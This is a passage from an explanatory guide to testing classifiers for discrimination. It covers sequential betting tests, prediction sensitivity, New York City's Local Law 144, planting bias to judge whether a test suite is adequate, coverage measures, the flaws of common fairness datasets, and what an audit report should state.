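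Sequential tests keep the risk at 5% however often the tester looks. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), Chugg and co-authors describe one based on an imaginary gambler who bets that the classifier is unfair. A simple version for the lender works like this:

1. The gambler starts with $1. The tester pairs each new purple applicant with a new green one, in order of arrival.
2. If only the green applicant gets a loan, the gambler's money grows by 20%. If only the purple applicant does, it shrinks by 20%. If both get the same answer, it stays the same.
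3. The tester raises the alarm if the money ever reaches $20.

If the two groups have the same chance of approval, gains and losses are equally likely, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 to 5%. The tester can therefore check the result after every pair and stop as soon as it is clear.

Suppose the lender approves 50% of green applicants and 30% of purple ones. In 35% of pairs only the green applicant is approved, and in 15% only the purple one is, so the money grows by about 3% per pair and typically reaches $20 after around 100 pairs. A single planned test with 80% power would need about 93 people in each group, so being able to keep looking requires few extra applicants here. To watch 12 subgroups together, the tester can give each its own gambler and raise the limit to $240, which takes about 180 pairs to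 reach.

This simple version is slower to detect unfairness after a long fair period. If the lender approves 30% of both groups for the first 500 pairs, the gambler's money typically falls to about a cent. If the lender then starts to favour green applicants as above, the alarm takes about 240 pairs instead of 100. The method of Chugg and co-authors adjusts the stake to past results, so it loses less while the lender is fair. A tester can also start a new gambler every month, but has to raise the limits to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

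### Checking individual decisions as they happen

Sequential tests watch group rates, so they share the blind spots of other group tests. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Continual Audit of Individual Fairness in Deployed Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, propose a check that gives every decision its own score. Prediction sensitivity measures how strongly a decision depends on the features that reveal a person's protected status:

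PS(x) = w₁ × |g₁| + w₂ × |g₂| + … + wₙ × |gₙ|

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to feature i. A second model predicts protected status from the other features, and the weight wᵢ is how much feature i contributes to that prediction. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a lender's score rises by 0.05 for each point of income, 0.04 for each point of savings and 0.01 for each year at an address. If the second model gives these features weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.005 + 0.008 + 0.007, or 0.020. If the lender raised the effect of each year at an address to 0.05, the sensitivity would rise to 0.048. Unlike an attribute-swap test, this measure can catch discrimination through proxies. The lender needs records of race to train the second model, but doesn't need to know the applicant's race at the time of the decision.

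In experiments with synthetic data, Maughan and colleagues found that very high scores identified unfair predictions well, but they acknowledge that borderline cases were harder. They also prove that prediction sensitivity gives an upper bound on individual unfairness. However, a gradient describes only small changes around one person, so it can be near zero even when a slightly larger change, toward the other group, would produce a very different decision.

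The check can also raise false alarms because it ignores the signs of the gradients. If an insurer uses race to cancel out the racial part of a preference for red cars, that correction makes its prices counterfactually fair but also produces a high score. Prediction sensitivity is therefore better for choosing which decisions a person should review than for declaring any of them discriminatory.

### New York City's Local Law 144

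New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, is one of the few laws that prescribe the calculations in a fairness audit. It covers software that makes or substantially assists hiring and promotion decisions. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that it uses the software.

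For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor has to do this for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The combinations are the law's best feature because they can reveal discrimination that testing sex and race separately would miss. If equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women applied, and a tool accepted only the Black men and the white women, the impact ratios would be 1.00 for both races and both sexes, but 0 for Black women and white men.

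An impact ratio based on the median score can hide a disparity among the people an employer selects. Suppose 100 green and 100 purple people apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews the 20 people with the highest scores, and 18 of them are green, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11.

The law also omits a good deal:

- It covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.
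- It requires no error rates or other evidence that the tool picks suitable people, so a tool that gives everyone the same high rating would do well.
- It requires no margins of error. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still include that category's size and rate. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, that could be a group of 1,900 people, which is plenty to measure.
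- It sets no pass mark. The four-fifths rule is not part of the law, and an employer can publish a terrible ratio and carry on, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

Enforcement has been weak. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered. An employer with a bad audit result therefore has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

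The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that a program has rejected them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the department had received two complaints in two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

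### Rules elsewhere

Other American states have mostly regulated the result instead of the calculation. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have made an employer's bias testing, or lack of testing, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, and they require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. Neither state requires employers to publish an audit, as New York does. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk systems in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

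The EU's AI Act puts more weight on what happens after release. Its high-risk category covers decisions on public benefits, hiring and credit, so it would probably include a system like Smart Check. Providers must examine their data for bias and keep collecting information on how the system performs in use. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The act does not specify a fairness measure, an acceptable gap or the combinations of attributes to test. These duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

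## Judging whether a test suite is good enough

An audit can meet every legal requirement with tests that would miss serious discrimination. A direct way to check the tests is to plant known discrimination in a copy of the classifier and see which tests detect it. Software engineers do this with ordinary bugs and call it mutation testing.

### Four planted defects

Take a lender with 10,000 applicants, 2,500 for each combination of race (green or purple) and sex. At the start, the classifier approves 50% of every group. The tester makes four copies and gives each copy one defect:

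- Two-way sex bias: changing the applicant's sex changes the decision for 10% of applicants. Half of them would get the loan only as men and half only as women.
- Race and sex combined: the classifier approves 70% of green men and purple women, but only 30% of green women and purple men.
- Postcode: race is not an input, but the classifier favours postcodes where more green people live. It approves 60% of green applicants and 40% of purple ones.
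- Small subgroup: the classifier approves only 25% of the 50 purple women over 70.

Apart from the postcode copy, the classifier takes race, sex and age directly as inputs. The subgroup search covers 1,590 groups, including each race and each sex on its own. The corrected significance test checks whether any of their gaps is too large to be due to chance.

| Planted defect | Single-attribute group test | Attribute-swap test | Subgroup search | Corrected significance test |
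|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way sex bias | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Race and sex combined | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Postcode | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Small subgroup | Missed | Caught if the tester swaps every record | Caught if the size limit is below 0.5% | Usually missed |

With the two-way sex bias, 45% of applicants get the loan whatever their sex, 5% get it only if they are men, and 5% only if they are women. Both sexes therefore have a 50% approval rate, and the group test finds no gap. In the swap test, changing the applicants' sex changes 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, and even 50 random swaps would miss the defect only about once in 200 attempts. The subgroup search finds nothing because the affected people are spread evenly over races and ages, so there is no difference to test for significance. If the bias favoured men among green applicants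 and women among purple ones, the search would find approval rates of 55% for the favoured sex and 45% for the other in each race.

When race and sex act together, the average approval rate for each race and each sex is still 50%. But green men are approved 70% of the time and purple men 30%, so if the two groups are otherwise alike, changing every man's race must change at least 40% of the decisions about men. The search finds that the approval rate for green women is 20 points below the 50% average. In a group of 2,500 people, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is one point, so the gap is 20 standard errors, more than the 4.16 the corrected test requires.

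The postcode defect shows up as soon as the tester compares races. The purple rate is ten points below normal, or about 14 standard errors, so the difference is still significant after the correction. The swap test misses the defect because it has no race field to change.

The small subgroup loses only 12 or 13 loans, which lowers the approval rate for all women by 0.25 percentage points. Those 12 or 13 women would get a loan if the tester changed their sex. If there are also 50 purple men over 70, a similar number of them would lose a loan under the same change. That makes about 25 discriminatory instances in 10,000 applications, and a random sample of 280 would miss them all about half the time. A subgroup search with a 5% size limit, like TestSGD's, would skip these women because they make up only 0.5% of applicants.

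For a group of 50, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 7.1 points

so the 25-point gap is about 3.5 standard errors. If the tester had planned to look at this group alone, that would be strong evidence, since chance produces such a gap only once in about 2,500 tries. But among 1,590 fair groups, chance would produce 0.65 gaps of that size on average. To pass the corrected limit, the lender would have to approve no more than 10 of the 50 women. A classifier with a true rate of 25% does this in only about 26% of samples.

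One run is therefore not enough for a defect near the limit. The tester should plant the defect many times, in different samples and at different strengths, and record how often each test finds it. With a true rate of 15% instead of 25%, the corrected test would succeed about 88% of the time. The tester should also run every test on the unaltered classifier, because a test that always raises an alarm would catch every planted defect.

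The swap test and the subgroup search together can catch all four defects, but not every mixture of them. For example, a classifier that never reads sex, and instead uses hobbies that help men as often as they help women, would pass all four tests. To catch it, the tester would need to compare people who differ in hobbies as well as sex, using a causal model or a pairing method such as FlipTest.

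### Studies that planted bias

Researchers have occasionally planted bias to check their own detection methods, as Tramèr and colleagues did with FairTest. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) went further in *fAux*, comparing several individual fairness tests on eight artificial data sets. They built these by joining unrelated real data sets, such as records of backache patients and telescope readings. The telescope label served as the protected attribute, and they matched the records so that it correlated with backache. A classifier that used the telescope readings to predict backache was therefore discriminating, and the researchers could calculate which predictions this affected.

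Their own test, fAux, checks whether the classifier's gradient aligns with that of a second model, which predicts the protected attribute. Prediction sensitivity also uses such a model. The table shows average precision, which is 1 if a test ranks every unfair prediction above every fair one. Each figure is a mean over four data sets.

| Test | Features side by side | Features multiplied together |
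|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to any small change | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Directed search of Maity and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| FlipTest | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| fAux | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| fAux with rescaled gradients | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Multiplying the features together mixes the protected information into every column, which made the task harder for most of the tests. The version of fAux with rescaled gradients still did well, but the comparison favours it because the planted bias was the kind it was designed to find. Castiglione and colleagues also found that fAux was little better than guessing when the bias was weak, at 0.25 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

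Most other work with planted bias evaluates repairs. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022), for example, adds a known bias to clean data, applies a repair, and compares the resulting predictions with the original labels. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses the BiasOnDemand generator with six settings, covering imbalanced groups, historical bias and measurement errors. Using the same data to compare detection methods would be more informative than most existing comparisons.

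### Comparing tools by what they find

When no bias has been planted, researchers usually compare tools by the number of discriminatory instances they find. Ma and colleagues ran four tools on the same seven tasks. Aequitas found 123 instances on average, SG 371, EIDIG 3,097 and ADF 3,621. When they gave Aequitas better starting points, its average rose to 3,225. The classifiers hadn't changed, so a low count may reflect the search more than the classifier. The ranking also depended on the data. EIDIG found more instances than ADF on the census tasks but fewer on the COMPAS and bank tasks.

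Users also need different things from a tool. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) introduces DICE, which found up to 20 times as many instances as earlier tools. But Aequitas found its first instance in 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 1.46 seconds for DICE, and one instance is enough to show that a classifier fails the swap test. Some counts are also inflated by duplicates, as in the published results for Themis, according to *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018).

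How well a testing tool performs also depends on the classifier and its training data. In *Contexts Matter*, Du and Chen (2024) reviewed 53 papers and found that most evaluated their tools under ideal conditions, with well-tuned models and unbiased training data. They then ran Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG on 12 data sets under less ideal conditions. The tools did better at finding discriminatory instances than under ideal conditions in only 15 of 36 cases when the models were badly tuned, and in 23 when the labels were biased. A tool's published results may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will perform on a bank's own model.

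### Coverage measures

In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of the program's code that the tests execute, so low coverage shows that some code is untested. Coverage is uninformative for a lending model that adds up weighted features, because a single application from an applicant of any race executes the whole formula. Coverage is then complete even if the tests never compare applicants of different races. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes the adequacy of fairness tests as an open problem and suggests adapting existing coverage measures.

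For neural networks, the best-known adaptation is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. Other measures count neurons pushed beyond their usual range, or score how much the inputs differ from the training data. Du and Chen found that neuron coverage and the difference measures generally rose with the share of discriminatory instances, while the extreme-activity measures tended to be misleading. However, they counted low values of the extreme-activity measures as good, whereas testers normally want high ones, so the scoring may partly explain why those measures seemed misleading. Most of the correlations were weak when they varied the models' settings.

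*Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics* (2021) reports much stronger correlations, of at least 0.85, between the fairness of the models and three measures based on whole layers of a network. But this makes these measures doubtful as measures of coverage, because a low score could mean either a poor set of tests or an unfair model.

Measuring coverage of people is more useful than measuring coverage of neurons. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) reports the share of people in the test data who have at least one sufficiently similar person to compare with. This share was high on most data sets but only 73% to 75% on WHAS, so an individual fairness test can't assess about a quarter of the people in that data set.

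Testers can do the same for subgroups. Suppose the lender's two races, two sexes and eight age bands form 32 combinations, and the tests cover only the 24 with at least 150 members. If the other eight contain 400 people, the tests cover 96% of the applicants but only 75% of the combinations. A report should give both figures, since the 96% alone doesn't show how many small groups the tester left out.

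### What common toolkits can detect

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 are free toolkits that calculate group measures and include methods for reducing gaps. Fairlearn can compare approval rates for every combination of the attributes the tester supplies, so it would reveal the planted defect in race and sex combined. But it doesn't search for the worst-treated subgroup, so a tester who supplied only race and sex would not find out how the classifier treats the women over 70.

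AI Fairness 360 includes a search, the bias scan method, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst subgroup. Matilla and colleagues point out these limits in a comparison that favours their own toolkit. Neither Fairlearn nor AI Fairness 360 provides an attribute-swap test as a standard measure, so a tester who relied on their usual reports would miss the two-way sex bias. A tester who can run the classifier on altered records can write a swap test in a few lines of code.

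Many tools also assume two groups. *Where to Intervene?* notes that the repair methods in AI Fairness 360 natively handle only yes-or-no decisions and protected attributes with two values. *Fairmetrics* (2025), a package for the statistical language R, has the same restriction, partly because researchers disagree about how to measure fairness across three or more groups. A tester who merges several minorities into one group to use such a tool may average out a gap between them.

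Fairness testing tools can be hard to get running. *From Literature to Practice* (2024) describes a hands-on review in which only one tool, Scikit-fairness, received regular updates. All the others were designed mainly for data sets with two classes. *Bita* (2025) reports that tools often have broken dependencies and little documentation.

### Three old data sets

Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, examined 95 papers and found that three data sets were especially common. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, traced the origins of these data sets and described their flaws.

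| | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using it, out of 95 | 48 | 37 | 30 |
| Source | US census survey, 1994 | A bank in southern Germany, 1973–75 | Broward County, Florida, 2013–14 |
| Recorded outcome | Income above $50,000 | Every instalment paid on time | New arrest within two years |
| Main problem | The cut-off is arbitrary and affects the fairness results | Nobody can recover the applicants' sex | Arrests depend on where police patrol |

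The German data have the most damaging problem. One code covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced, but the original documentation wrongly listed it as female. Results about sex in these data are therefore unreliable, including those of Du and Chen for CausalFT. Balashankar and Lees's finding that the data contain no single women may also result from the faulty codes. In addition, everyone in the data received a loan, so the records can't show how the bank treated the people it refused.

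*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced replacements for Adult, built from US census surveys that cover several years and every state. But *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) says that researchers still mostly evaluate repairs on one data set at a time, usually one of these three.

Researchers also simplify data in ways that remove small groups. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) studied 142 papers. COMPAS records six racial categories, but of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race, 53 reduced it to two groups and only one kept all six. Success on data with only two racial groups is no evidence that a method can find discrimination against Native American defendants. Of the 36 data sets in the study, none recorded religion and only three recorded disability or health, and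 no paper used disability or health as a protected attribute.

Small choices in preparing the data can also reverse the results. Simson and colleagues found that nine papers had used the same bank marketing data in seven different ways, for example by dividing age at different points. They trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by predictive performance and by equalized odds. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the equalized odds rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04, so the fairest model in one version could be among the least fair in another.

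More data sets would help. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) collected 44 data sets and tried seven repair methods on 136 combinations of data set and protected attributes. No method was consistently best. But even a large, recent collection rarely records who suffered discrimination, so researchers can't count the cases a test misses. Testers who plant defects in their own data can count them, because they know what the tests should find. They can also see how the tests perform on their own applicants.

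### What a test report should state

A report should contain enough detail for a reader to work out what kinds of discrimination the tests could have missed. For the lender with 10,000 applicants, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Every group's approval rate is within five points of the overall rate, and no decision changes when race, sex or age does |
| Groups tested | Two races, two sexes, eight age bands and 24 of their 32 combinations |
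| Groups left out | Eight combinations with 400 applicants in total, and all groups defined by disability or religion, which the lender doesn't record |
| Smallest detectable gap | 3 points between races, 10 points for a combination with 400 members, 16 points for one with 150 |
| Source of inputs | All 10,000 applications from six months, plus copies with race, sex or age changed |
| Planted defects | Found all four, but missed the two-way sex bias when it worked through hobbies |
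| Who decides | A named director, after hearing from applicants' representatives |

The detectable gaps are those the tests would find 80% of the time, and the figures for combinations are adjusted for 24 comparisons. The audit's target is five points, but a combination would need about 1,500 members for the tests to detect a gap that small. The report therefore shouldn't claim that the small combinations meet the target, and it should mark most of them "insufficient information".

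The report should name the source of the inputs, give the version of the data, and explain how the tester grouped ages and races and handled missing values. The bank marketing example shows how much these choices can matter.

Finally, someone has to decide whether a difference is justified. If the postcode copy approves 60% of green applicants and 40% of purple ones, the lender may answer that postcode predicts repayment. The tester can check that claim and measure how much accuracy the lender would lose without postcode. Engineers shouldn't settle whether that accuracy is worth a 20-point gap by quietly choosing a threshold, because the question isn't technical.

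*How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) argues that under-represented groups should help choose the test cases and define what counts as a failure, and that testers should treat disagreements as part of the work. The people consulted won't always agree, so the test report should name who made the decision, their reasons, and any objections they overruled. This gives a rejected applicant or a regulator something specific to challenge.
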